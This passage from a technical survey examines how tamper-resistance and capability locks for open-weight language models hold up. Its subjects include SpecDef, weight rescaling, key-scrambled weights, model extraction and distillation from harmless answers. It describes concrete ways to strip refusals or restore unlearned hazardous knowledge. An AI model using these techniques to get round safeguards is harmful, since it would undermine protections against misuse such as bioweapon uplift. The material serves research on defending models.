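However, someone attacking a lock can ask the model a forbidden question after every step and stop when it answers. Someone removing a watermark usually can't check whether the mark is gone, because they lack the secret key, so they have to continue until mixing has probably removed it. Experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues on removing watermarks show that this kind of feedback is useful. The attack succeeded on 26% of texts when it ran for a fixed number of steps, but it would have succeeded on 36% if the attacker had known when the detector's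 score was lowest.

How easily an attacker can use the walk to remove or find a property depends on how common that property is among the models the walk can reach. If the walk mixes and a share $\rho$ of the models in its long-run distribution have the property, each walk ends at a model with the property with probability about $\rho$. An attacker who can test the result therefore needs about $1/(1-\rho)$ walks to get a model without the property and about $1/\rho$ walks to get one with it.

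If only 1% of equally good models would show a particular refusal, one random walk among those models will almost certainly lose it. But if the attacker wants a model that reproduces 400 invented facts of 10 bits each, and the benchmark doesn't test them, the share of models that reproduce them all by chance is about $2^{-4000}$, so the attacker would need about $2^{4000}$ walks. The watermark argument avoids this difficulty because the remover only needs to lose a rare property. The same asymmetry holds for the program with a hole, where making another hole is easy but filling the first is infeasible.

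The difference matters even for a model that has the dangerous skill behind a built-in filter. If the benchmark tests only harmless abilities, the walk does not protect that skill, which may be as rare among good models as the refusal. A walk that continued until it mixed would probably lose both the refusal and the skill. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of breaking the filter and a 0.1% chance of destroying the skill. An attacker who tests the model after every step and stops as soon as the filter breaks will lose the skill first in about 9% of attempts. An attacker who takes 5,000 steps without testing has less than a 1% chance of keeping the skill.

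The walk is therefore a real threat to a trained-in refusal if the attacker stops in time. The experiments with password-locked models support this, since small random changes to one model's weights partly restored its hidden performance. But the assumption that many changes preserve quality would probably fail for a filter inside a securely obfuscated program, because small changes to the scrambled logic gates would tend to break the whole program.

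The walk does not threaten a model that lacks the skill. Like self-correction, it gives the holder of a securely key-locked model S at best. Finding the key by random changes is no easier than guessing it, because benchmark scores do not improve when only part of the key is right.

Fine-tuning can succeed where the walk cannot, because each training example gives a direction in which to change the weights. The estimate of $1/\rho$ walks therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a textbook to restore the skill.

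## Rewriting weights without changing what the model does

Because fine-tuning follows the gradient, a developer could try to publish a version of the model that gives the same outputs but responds badly to training. Changing a network's weights or layers without changing any of its outputs is called function-preserving rewriting. Its ideal form is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which would make all equivalent programs of the same size look alike but would turn the network into scrambled logic gates. Simpler rewritings leave an ordinary network that runs at close to its normal speed.

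### The same outputs with different gradients

A simple network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input $x$ by each in turn. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the output is $6x$. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 gives $a=20$ and $b=0.3$, but the output is still $6x$ for every input.

Suppose an attacker wants the output for $x=1$ to be 7. They train with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-7)^2$, whose gradient is $(ab-7)b$ with respect to $a$ and $(ab-7)a$ with respect to $b$.

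| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $a$, $b$ | 2, 3 | 20, 0.3 |
| Output for $x=1$ | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for $a$, $b$ | −3, −2 | −0.3, −20 |
| Output after one step at learning rate 0.01 | 6.13 | 10.00 |
| Output after one step at learning rate 0.0025 | 6.03 | 7.00 |

The rescaled network overshoots at the higher rate, and the next two steps take it to −2 and then 34. At the lower rate, it reaches the target in one step, while the original barely moves. So the same rewriting can ruin training or speed it up, depending on the learning rate.

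Larger networks have the same freedom. A developer can scale one weight matrix up and the next one down by the same factor if scaling the input of the function between them scales its output equally. ReLU meets this condition because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Attention layers in transformers have another symmetry. Each token gets two lists of numbers, a query and a key (unrelated to secret keys), and the product of one token's query and another's key determines how much one token influences the other. Multiplying all queries by 8 and dividing all keys by 8 leaves every product unchanged.

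### Stretching weights to stop training

Rosati and colleagues, who found that ten earlier defences all failed, built their own on this idea. They considered three ways to slow gradient descent. The first was to trap it in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and infeasible to find on purpose. The second was to start it far from the weights the attacker wants, but fine-tuning only needs a short move from the pretrained weights. They therefore chose the third, which was to make the loss surface more sharply curved.

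Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and high curvature forces the attacker to use a low learning rate. Because all the weights normally share one rate, this slows learning in directions with lower curvature. Suppose the curvature is $10^8$ in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent is then stable only below a rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, at which the error in the second direction takes about 35 million steps to halve. Rounding adds to the attacker's difficulty, and according to Rosati and colleagues, many language models stop learning altogether at rates below $10^{-6}$.

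They prove a lower bound on the curvature that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. Their method, SpecDef, picks a few layers, multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each by a factor $\alpha$, and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the same directions back. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, takes less than 15 seconds.

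In the main test, they applied SpecDef with $\alpha=10{,}000$ to a Llama-3.1-8B model from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed biological knowledge. They then tried to restore the knowledge at five learning rates.

| Learning rate | WMDP-Bio score with ELM alone | With ELM and SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 60.7% after 120 steps | 19.5%, collapsed after 10 steps |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 63.5% after 33 steps | 17.1%, collapsed after 10 steps |
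| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4% after 30 steps | 17.6%, collapsed after 10 steps |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 62.1% after 23 steps | 19.1%, collapsed after 10 steps |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 67.1% after 20 steps | 19.5%, collapsed after 10 steps |

"Collapsed" means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had at least doubled. Random guessing on this test would score 25%. Three optimisers designed to cope with curvature didn't get around the defence either. Even with the best of them, Muon, the model collapsed once $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

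The multiplier has to be large enough. On gpt-oss-20b, $\alpha=10{,}000$ made training collapse at all three learning rates tested. With $\alpha=1{,}000$ and the lowest rate, at least one run collapsed, but the model still reached an average of 67% after 16 steps, while the unprotected model took 580 steps to pass 60%. The smaller multiplier made the attack faster, just as rescaling makes the two-weight network learn faster when the learning rate is low.

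SpecDef also blocks training regardless of the data, so a hospital trying to adapt the model to its own records would fail just as an attacker would. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that later methods can target particular data. For now, the defence removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

### What an informed attacker pays

An attacker who knows how SpecDef works can reverse it, so Rosati and colleagues do not claim that it is secure. They also prove a more general limit. If the largest singular value in a network with $n$ weight matrices is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, which makes the network about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is one million, doubling the network's size reduces the largest singular value to 1,000, and making the network six times as large reduces it to 10.

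The limit applies to a broad but specific class of methods and networks:

- The network alternates weight matrices with activation functions that act on each number separately.
- The training data are bounded, and the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify differences much.
- The method leaves the outputs unchanged, up to a small tolerance, and can raise the largest curvature above any level the developer chooses.

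Rosati and colleagues prove that any method in this class must work through the weight matrices, and that an attacker can undo it with the effort described above. Under further technical assumptions, the result also holds for other common architectures. They conclude that every method of prolonging harmful training is vulnerable to the same attack. This broader conclusion also relies on arguments from earlier research, outside the proof, for dismissing local minima and distance. The class does not include locks that encrypt the capability or leave it out.

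The theorem is about singular values, so only experiments can show that training recovers. One experiment used SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model whose refusals an attacker can normally remove in 10 training steps. After SpecDef stretched every layer, the attacker needed a model about four times as large to remove the refusals at $\alpha=10^5$, six times as large at $10^6$ and ten times as large at $10^7$. At $10^7$, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

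This is a nuisance for an attacker with one graphics card, but it falls far short of what cryptographers require, which is that the attacker's work grow faster than any polynomial in the security parameter while the honest user's work grows slowly. The largest number that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, can store is about $2^{128}$, or $3.4\times10^{38}$. If a developer could use a multiplier that large, the formula implies that the attacker would have to enlarge the model about 39 times to bring the multiplier down to 10. Trying every 128-bit key takes $3.4\times10^{38}$ attempts. Each extra decimal digit in the multiplier adds about one more copy of the model to the attacker's enlarged version, whereas each extra decimal digit in a key multiplies the number of attempts by ten.

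Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods to prevent accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a safeguard. They expect the methods to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons.

### No information, and recovery in one step

SpecDef leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and is meant to keep training from reaching it, whereas filtering and unlearning are meant to remove the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing the knowledge does not guarantee that relearning it will be slow.

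Knowledge is measured here by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For filtering, it is measured between the weights and the excluded data. For unlearning, it is measured between the correct answer to a question and the model's internal representation of that question.

Function-preserving rewriting leaves both quantities unchanged but alters the speed of training. A guarantee that depends only on mutual information must therefore promise the same number of steps for every equivalent form of a model. If $\tau(\theta)$ is the number of steps the attacker needs from weights $\theta$, and $I$ is the mutual information, then the promised number $B(I)$ satisfies

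$$B(I)\le\inf_{\theta'}\tau(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over all the equivalent forms. The fastest form sets the limit.

Equivalent forms of a model can differ a great deal in how quickly they relearn something. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to forget how to tell two kinds of news article apart. It relearned the distinction in 280 steps, or in 25 when they first multiplied its queries by 32 and divided its keys by 32. This was a single run, and both forms did best at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so the gap might have been smaller at a higher rate.

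In an extreme case, a model can learn the capability in one gradient step. Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the correct answer be $X$, and let the model output $aX$ with $a=0$. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The mutual information between $a$ and the excluded data is also zero, because $a$ never depended on any harmful data. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a=0$ is $-1$, so one step of size 1 sets $a$ to 1 and makes the model always right. A guarantee that relies only on these two measures therefore cannot ensure that learning the capability takes more than one step.

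Adding a second weight gives a model with output $abX$. The output is zero at both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so it carries no information about $X$ in either case. Gradient descent repairs the first setting in one step but never moves the second, where the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both zero. An unlearning method that stops as soon as the information is gone could end at either setting.

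Conversely, information can survive when the behaviour has nearly vanished. Rosati and colleagues consider a one-weight model trained on a single harmful example, labelled $+1$ or $-1$, and then on harmless ones that pull the weight back towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, fifty harmless steps shrink the weight from 0.1 to about 0.0005. The harmful label can still be read exactly from the weight's sign, but this barely helps an attacker. Reducing the loss to 0.1 at the same learning rate takes 8 steps, compared with 7 if the harmful example had come last.

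These examples disprove a universal guarantee, but they are weak evidence about how fast a real model relearns. In the one-step model, the input is already the answer, so training only has to connect it to the output. A language model that knows general biology well may likewise already have some useful features, but relearning a long laboratory procedure takes more than adding a single connection.

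### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested two published models from the *Deep Ignorance* project, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The developers had filtered the training data for only one of them. In the attack, Rosati and colleagues trained each model on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, using plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They ran the attack three times on each model's published form and three times on one rescaled form.

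| Model | Queries multiplied by | Updates to first reach 60% in training | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported for these models is an artefact of the form in which the weights were published, and that filtering itself may have little or no effect.

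The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The two nearly equal scores are for questions the models had just trained on. On new questions, the filtered model still scored six points lower, though a difference of that size is uncertain with only 100 questions. More importantly, the researchers ran a sped-up form of the filtered model but not of the unfiltered one. By their own argument about the fastest form, a fair comparison would speed up both.

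In its published form, the filtered model was also only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, taking 150 updates to reach 60% rather than 125. In earlier tests by Rosati and colleagues, which used a different optimiser, the strongly filtered model took about twelve times as many steps as an ordinary Llama model at the highest rate. Showing that rescaling removes a gap of that size would be much better evidence against filtering.

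Rosati and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they limit the finding to these runs and this number of updates and accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. The results do establish that a relearning time measured on one form of a model is a poor guide to the relearning times of its other forms. In the lock game, the attacker who holds only S can rescale S before training it. A developer estimating how much protection deletion gives should therefore measure relearning time on the form that relearns fastest among those they can find.

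### Scrambling weights with a secret key

A developer can also rewrite the weights so that the network works only with a key. Suppose one layer outputs the numbers 2 and 5, and the next multiplies them by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results to get 26. If the published file lists those weights as 4 and 3, the result is 23. The key is the instruction to swap the 2 and the 5 before multiplying, which gives 26 again. With thousands of numbers, there are far too many orders to try them all.

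In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use such a shuffle to stop people from running a commercial model without a licence. They place it at a point in the network where a few unusually large values strongly affect the output. Before shuffling, they apply a rotation that spreads these values evenly, so that an attacker can't recover most of the performance by putting a few important numbers back in place. Later weights cancel the rotation. The chip stores the secret order and rearranges the numbers as they pass through. With a 7,168-bit key, this adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

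Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Attackers who could also query a working copy put at most 86% of the numbers back in place when the shuffle covered 256 of them, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. The evidence for LLA's security is a set of attacks that each failed within two hours. There is no proof that finding the order is as hard as a recognised mathematical problem, although Li and colleagues describe this type of locking as offering guaranteed security. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked part from a working copy's answers.

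*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), an older scheme, scrambles every weight by combining it with its own key, derived from a master key, and passing the result through a substitution table from the AES cipher. It was tested on three small image classifiers, the largest with about 1.25 million parameters. With a wrong key, the networks performed no better than chance, and fine-tuning them on 10% of the original training data did not help. The fine-tuning result is limited evidence of security, because scrambled weights are a poor starting point for training and an attacker could train a new network from scratch instead. The scheme also uses only parts of AES, so the security of the full cipher does not carry over to it.

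Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for each query, which is meant to keep an unlocked copy out of memory. But, as with the encrypted add-on, a licensed user who controls the computer could record the decrypted weights. Ordinary encryption is a simpler and much better tested way to keep a stored file secret.

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) leaves the weights readable and trains the network to depend on a secret signal. The signal is a random mixture of a few secret patterns, and the user's software feeds it in between layers. Training on correct signals alone often fails because the network learns to ignore them. One image classifier trained this way scored 90.4% with a correct signal and 90.1% with a wrong one. *SpanKey* therefore adds a "reject" answer and trains the network to choose it when the signal is wrong. The classifier then scores 90.3% with a correct signal and zero with a wrong one or none.

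Yan does not claim that SpanKey is cryptographically secure, and states that the lock fails if the weights leak and the attacker has a small amount of labelled data. Publishing the weights puts every holder in that position, so by Yan's own account SpanKey is unsuitable as a capability lock.

A similar warning applies to the scheme in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. Its "key" is the set of missing weights, not a cryptographic key, and the paper leaves storing it to trusted hardware.

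| Scheme | What the key does | Role of trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Unscrambles every weight | Stores the key when the model runs on a customer's device |
| LLA | Rearranges numbers inside one layer | Stores the key and does the rearranging |
| SpanKey | Supplies a signal between layers | None |
| *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* | Restores missing weights | Stores and releases the key |

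All four disable the entire model for people without the key, whereas a capability lock should leave them with a working S. When the hardware never reveals the key, the user also doesn't have the complete model, and what an attacker cannot get depends on the chip as well as the scrambling.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined what scrambling the weights contributes when trusted hardware does part of the computation. The trusted hardware is a protected area of a phone's or computer's processor, which is too slow to run a language model alone. In the systems they studied, the protected area sends scrambled weights to an ordinary graphics chip, which does the large multiplications. The protected area then corrects the results. The device's owner can see everything on the graphics chip but nothing in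 the protected area.

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but to correct the result, the protected area would have to multiply the input by all those numbers, which takes as much computation as running the layer itself. Practical schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, whose effects take little computation to undo. Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes scramble weights using combinations of four such operations, and that every combination leaves part of the original weights' structure visible. In their tests, an attacker who also had the public model from which the secret one was fine-tuned, and a little data for the task, could build a close substitute. LLA is not among the seven schemes, so this result does not directly apply to it.

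Zhou and colleagues then add two operations that mix the weights more thoroughly. Against the same attack, the extended scheme reduced the substitute's average accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. They did not design a new attack against the extended scheme, and they do not claim that it is secure in general.

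## What cryptographic secrecy assumes and published models do not provide

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the attackers who got past the scrambled weights already had most of what they wanted, because the secret model was a fine-tuned version of a public one. Cryptographic proofs usually assume that the secret exists nowhere else and that nobody can work out the protected function from its outputs. They also limit only what an attacker can learn from a program, not what the attacker can build with it. Published language models often violate these assumptions, and a cryptographic lock would be most useful in the cases where they don't.

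### Keys and textbooks

Cryptographers measure how hard a secret $X$ is to guess by its min-entropy,

$$H_\infty(X)=-\log_2\max_x\Pr[X=x].$$

The best single guess of a secret $X$ succeeds with probability $2^{-H_\infty(X)}$, where $H_\infty(X)$ is the min-entropy of $X$. A random 128-bit key has a min-entropy of 128 bits. Suppose 1% of users choose the same password and everyone else chooses a random 128-bit string. The average information in a password (its Shannon entropy) is about 127 bits, but the min-entropy is only 6.6 bits, because guessing the common password succeeds 1% of the time.

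A secret does not have to be perfectly random. *On Symmetric Encryption and Point Obfuscation* (Canetti, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) connects obfuscated password checks that release a hidden message with encryption that tolerates weak keys. The min-entropy of the keys only has to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter $\lambda$. If it were $c\log_2\lambda$ for some constant $c$, the best guess would succeed with probability $\lambda^{-c}$, which is not negligible.

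The attacker can also look things up. Let $Z$ be everything they can find in libraries, on the internet and in other models. The min-entropy that remains is

$$H_\infty(X\mid Z)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_x\Pr[X=x\mid Z=z]\Bigr].$$

An attacker who can read everything published still has 128 bits of uncertainty about a freshly drawn 128-bit key, because no publication contains it. The same attacker has no uncertainty about a laboratory procedure printed in a journal, however long the procedure is. Encrypting a file that contains the procedure still hides the file's contents, so the encryption theorem remains true, but the attacker doesn't need the file because the procedure is in the journal.

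Min-entropy also assumes that only one answer is correct. A key with one wrong bit is useless, but a procedure usually has many versions that work. Suppose a text is 4,000 bits long and all texts of that length are equally likely, but $2^{3980}$ of them would work for the attacker. An attacker who guesses once has a $2^{-4000}$ chance of matching the developer's exact text, but a $2^{-20}$ chance, or about one in a million, of finding a text that works.

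Knowing one document also helps in working out others, whereas knowing one random key does not help in guessing the next. Rosati and colleagues point out that a model that contains no information about the excluded documents may still have learned things from its other data that help with the harmful task. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fits this: filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to give more durable protection than filtering out niche scientific topics. This is plausibly because a model can partly reconstruct a niche topic from related material left in its training data.

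### Secrets that only the developer has

Some capabilities do depend on secrets in the cryptographic sense. For example, nobody could look up the invented facts that El Feghali and colleagues hid in their key-locked models. A developer might also train a model on unpublished measurements or a company's private records. A lock could keep such material secret as long as the encryption remains unbroken and nobody with the key leaks it.

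Min-entropy places no limit on the attacker's computing time, so it does not measure how hard a result is to compute. The prime factors of a public 2,048-bit number have a conditional min-entropy of zero, because the number determines them completely. But if the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Cryptographers therefore also use computational versions of min-entropy, which count only the guesses that an efficient adversary can produce.

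A model might, for instance, have learned from a list of software flaws that its developer found through months of automated searching. Anyone with the same budget could repeat the search, and the cost would fall over time. If it halved every year, a search that costs \$100 million today would cost about \$3 million in five years. A lock on the results would therefore only delay other people's access to them.

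A defender of the analogy with keys could argue that people's passwords are also easy to guess, and that cryptographers protect them anyway by making each guess slow. Trying every possibility for a password with 20 bits of min-entropy, drawn from about a million equally likely strings, takes 12 days at one second per guess. Collecting public knowledge is slow too. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a serious obstacle for attackers. They also know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a field, but with the ability to search for information, does as well on complex real tasks as a model with that knowledge.

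So public knowledge may be much harder to use than its zero min-entropy suggests. But a password attacker has to run the slow check for every guess, because nothing else can confirm the password, whereas someone can relearn a skill from textbooks without interacting with the lock. The effort that takes depends on the textbooks, the available base models and the cost of computing, and the lock's developer can't increase it.

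### How many answers it takes to copy a model

Obfuscation cannot protect a function that queries reveal completely. For a key-locked model, this is a concern only with approved users, because outsiders never receive an answer from H. A model with a built-in filter gives everyone answers from H on harmless subjects, so the concern extends to all users.

The third OML theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives a number of answers that is enough to copy a model $M$. It assumes that $M$ belongs to a class of functions with pseudo-dimension $d$, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical outputs. The attacker collects $N$ authorised answers to random prompts and picks the function in the class that fits them best. If

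$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copy's mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$. Cheng and colleagues do not specify the constant $C$.

Suppose $C=1$, $\delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and $d$ is 8 billion, the number of weights in a medium-sized language model. The attacker then needs about $8\times10^{11}$ answers. If 1,000 approved users each sent 100 prompts a day and pooled the answers, collecting that many would take about 22,000 years.

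Such a figure is weak evidence of safety, because the formula gives a number of answers sufficient for copying, and far fewer may be enough. Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that an owner has to issue fewer authorisations than this to prevent copying, but staying below the limit does not by itself prevent it. They note that for yes-or-no answers the requirement grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. A real attacker can also choose informative prompts and start from S or another public model instead of from nothing.

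The theorem can also greatly understate how hard copying is, because it does not limit the attacker's computing time. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs belongs to a class of $2^{128}$ functions, so $d$ is at most 128. With the same settings, about 13,000 answers are enough in principle. But finding the best fit could require trying $2^{128}$ keys, and by definition no efficient adversary can predict the remaining outputs.

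A further problem for capability locks is that the error is averaged over all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand requires the dangerous skill, a copy that gets all of those prompts completely wrong can still have a mean squared error of only 0.001. Under the theorem, it would qualify as an excellent copy even though it lacks the one skill the attacker wanted.

### Reading weights from the bends in a function

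For some networks, attackers can recover the weights from the outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a code-breaking problem. The attack relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which means the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off and the graph bends.

Suppose one neuron contributes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+5x_2-4)$ to the output. When it switches on, the slope of the output rises by 6 in the direction of $x_1$ and by 15 in the direction of $x_2$. The other neurons' slopes stay the same, so the change comes from this neuron alone, and its weights must be in the ratio 6 to 15, or 2 to 5. If the bend passes through $x_1=2$, $x_2=0$, then $2\times2+5\times0=4$, which gives the constant $-4$. The attacker can't distinguish these weights and this constant from ones twice as large with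 the factor 3 halved, but both give the same function.

The attacker still has to determine on which side of the bend the neuron is active. They can then remove the first layer and attack the next one in the same way. Carlini and colleagues extracted a 100,000-parameter network for recognising handwritten digits in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. On every input, the copy's output was within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of the original's.

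Later attacks need less time or less informative answers. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), the running time of the 2020 attack grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For a layer of 256 neurons, trying every combination of active sides would take $2^{256}$ attempts. The 2023 attack removes this exponential step. On an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters, the new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

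*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) extracted networks of up to 100,000 parameters using only the predicted label for each input. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that this method takes exponential time, although it needs only a polynomial number of queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports that researchers have since demonstrated complete extraction on trained models.

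Depth remains an obstacle to recovering a network's neurons. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to the target's gradients, internal values and parameters. On their largest test network, the attack still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ordinary ReLUs, and between 51 and 57 when it used leaky ReLUs, which never switch off completely.

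None of these attacks comes close to extracting a language model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on fairly small or simple networks. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, which is too coarse to locate a slight bend in the output. A prompt also consists of whole tokens, so the attacker can't change the input gradually until a neuron switches.

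The attacks matter more because they show that a system can meet the cryptographic definition of security and still reveal a network's weights. In the slides for the 2020 conference talk, Carlini (2020) advises, "Don't put neural networks in your ideal functionalities". An ideal functionality is an imaginary trusted party that receives an input and returns only the output. Cryptographers call a protocol secure if it reveals no more than this party would. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is defined by the same comparison. Both definitions allow whatever the outputs reveal, so neither protects the weights of a network whose outputs give them away.

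### Approximate copies and harmless answers

Someone who wants a skill doesn't need the original weights. Biswas and colleagues explain that two networks can make the same predictions with different parameters. That difference matters to a cryptanalyst trying to recover the original parameters, but not to an attacker who only wants the predictions.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated attacks that recover a network's weights from a chip's power consumption, with no measurement noise. Copying a network well enough to keep its normal accuracy took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than copying it exactly, but still took 5,000 for a simple eight-layer network. The same kind of attack recovered a complete AES cipher key with fewer than ten. They say this is partly because a cipher is meant to make its data look more random at every stage, while a network is meant to discard information, so the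 data in its deeper layers varies less and reveals less about the weights.

The usual way to make an approximate copy of a language model is distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers. If the first model is filtered to withhold a skill, its harmless answers could in principle reveal everything about that skill or nothing. Two values of a straight-line function determine all the others, whereas the permitted outputs of a punctured pseudorandom function give an efficient attacker no help in finding the missing one.

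Language models are somewhere in between. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that open models trained only on a stronger model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap with that model in a withheld capability. Answers from more distant subjects helped much less, and harmful data helped more. No obfuscation can stop this method from working, because it uses only the stronger model's answers. Deleting the skill doesn't stop it either if the clean model S gives the same harmless answers.

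Answers can also carry information that nobody notices. Cloud and colleagues reported an example, subliminal learning, in 2025. A model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquires the trait, although they contain no reference to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A favourite animal amounts to only a few bits of information, so the experiment is weak evidence that unrelated answers could convey thousands of bits of technical knowledge.

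The developer obtained H by running an efficient learning algorithm on examples. An attacker with similar examples and a similar budget could do the same, and could also use good answers from H as examples. This weakens the best argument for the analogy, which is that some functions are impossible to learn efficiently from their outputs and nobody has shown that every dangerous skill is easier to learn. The argument is much stronger when the attacker is an outsider facing a key-locked model, who gets no examples from H.

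### Changing a program without understanding it

The definition of VBB obfuscation limits what an attacker can learn from a program. *Non-Malleable Obfuscation* (Canetti and Varia, 2009) points out that it does not limit what the attacker can turn the program into. A scheme is malleable if someone can turn an obfuscated program into a related one without understanding either.

In one example, three graduate students share a computer. The administrator writes a login program that accepts three passwords, obfuscates it, and gives each student full control of the machine. Alice can read the program but can learn Bob's password only by guessing. But one secure way to obfuscate the program is to obfuscate each password check separately and run the three in sequence. Alice can then lock Bob out by replacing one of the other two checks, and trying the other if Bob's login still works.

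This is consistent with the earlier argument that VBB would protect a built-in filter against every modification, because the two cases differ in whether the attacker can carry out the test. VBB covers every yes-or-no test that the attacker could run on a modified program. The referee in the lock game asks ordinary questions about the dangerous subject, which the attacker could ask too. But testing whether Bob can still log in requires Bob's password, which Alice doesn't have.

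Canetti and Varia propose two stronger definitions. An obfuscator is functionally non-malleable if Alice can only make programs that she could also have made by using the original as a black box. This protects Bob's access, because querying the original doesn't help her remove his access. The definition can't prevent her from wrapping the login program in another program. For example, she could write one that accepts only passwords beginning with "Alice is great", removes those words and passes the rest to the original.

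An obfuscator is verifiably non-malleable if a checking procedure can detect such changes before the program runs. Alice can produce a modified version that passes the check only if she could have written it from queries alone. Both definitions imply VBB, so the impossibility theorem also applies to them. Canetti and Varia construct obfuscators for programs that accept a fixed number of passwords. One of these obfuscators ties the passwords together so that any change to the code destroys information about all of them. Its proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

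In that construction, tampering with the lock ruins everything else, which is what designers of locked models would like. It would still allow black-box use. Someone who holds the weights can wrap the obfuscated model in a program that supplies textbooks with every prompt, divide a task between it and other models, or use it to write training data. Verification could help a hosting platform confirm that its copy is the developer's original, but a digital signature on the file would do this more simply. Someone running the model at home can skip the check.

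### Obfuscation against fine-tuning

People who download weights often want to change them. Casper and colleagues see the freedom to use and adapt open-weight models without central control as key to the models' benefits, including wider research and less concentrated power. They mention the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

An obfuscated model offers little of this, because its weights describe logic gates. A unit that computes "$a$ AND $b$" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ returns 0 for the inputs 1 and 0. If a training step changes the $-1$ to $-0.9$, the unit returns 0.1, but the next gate was built to receive only 0 or 1. A training step shifts millions of such constants at once, so the obfuscated model would probably stop working long before it learned anything.

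Users also can't inspect what they have downloaded. Canetti and Varia describe customers who don't want to install an obfuscated program because it might contain a virus that no scanner could find. Canetti and Varia suggest a procedure that proves the program belongs to the advertised family. For a language model, nobody knows how to specify a family that includes every good model and excludes every harmful one.

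The conflict with fine-tuning is partly unavoidable. Suppose someone invented an efficient way to fine-tune obfuscated models, and the filtered model relearned its dangerous skill from 10 examples while S needed 10,000. Training both files on 10 examples and testing the results would reveal which file contained H. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rules this out when the filtered model and S compute the same function. Any such method must therefore treat the hidden parts of H as if they were absent, even when they would have helped with a harmless task.

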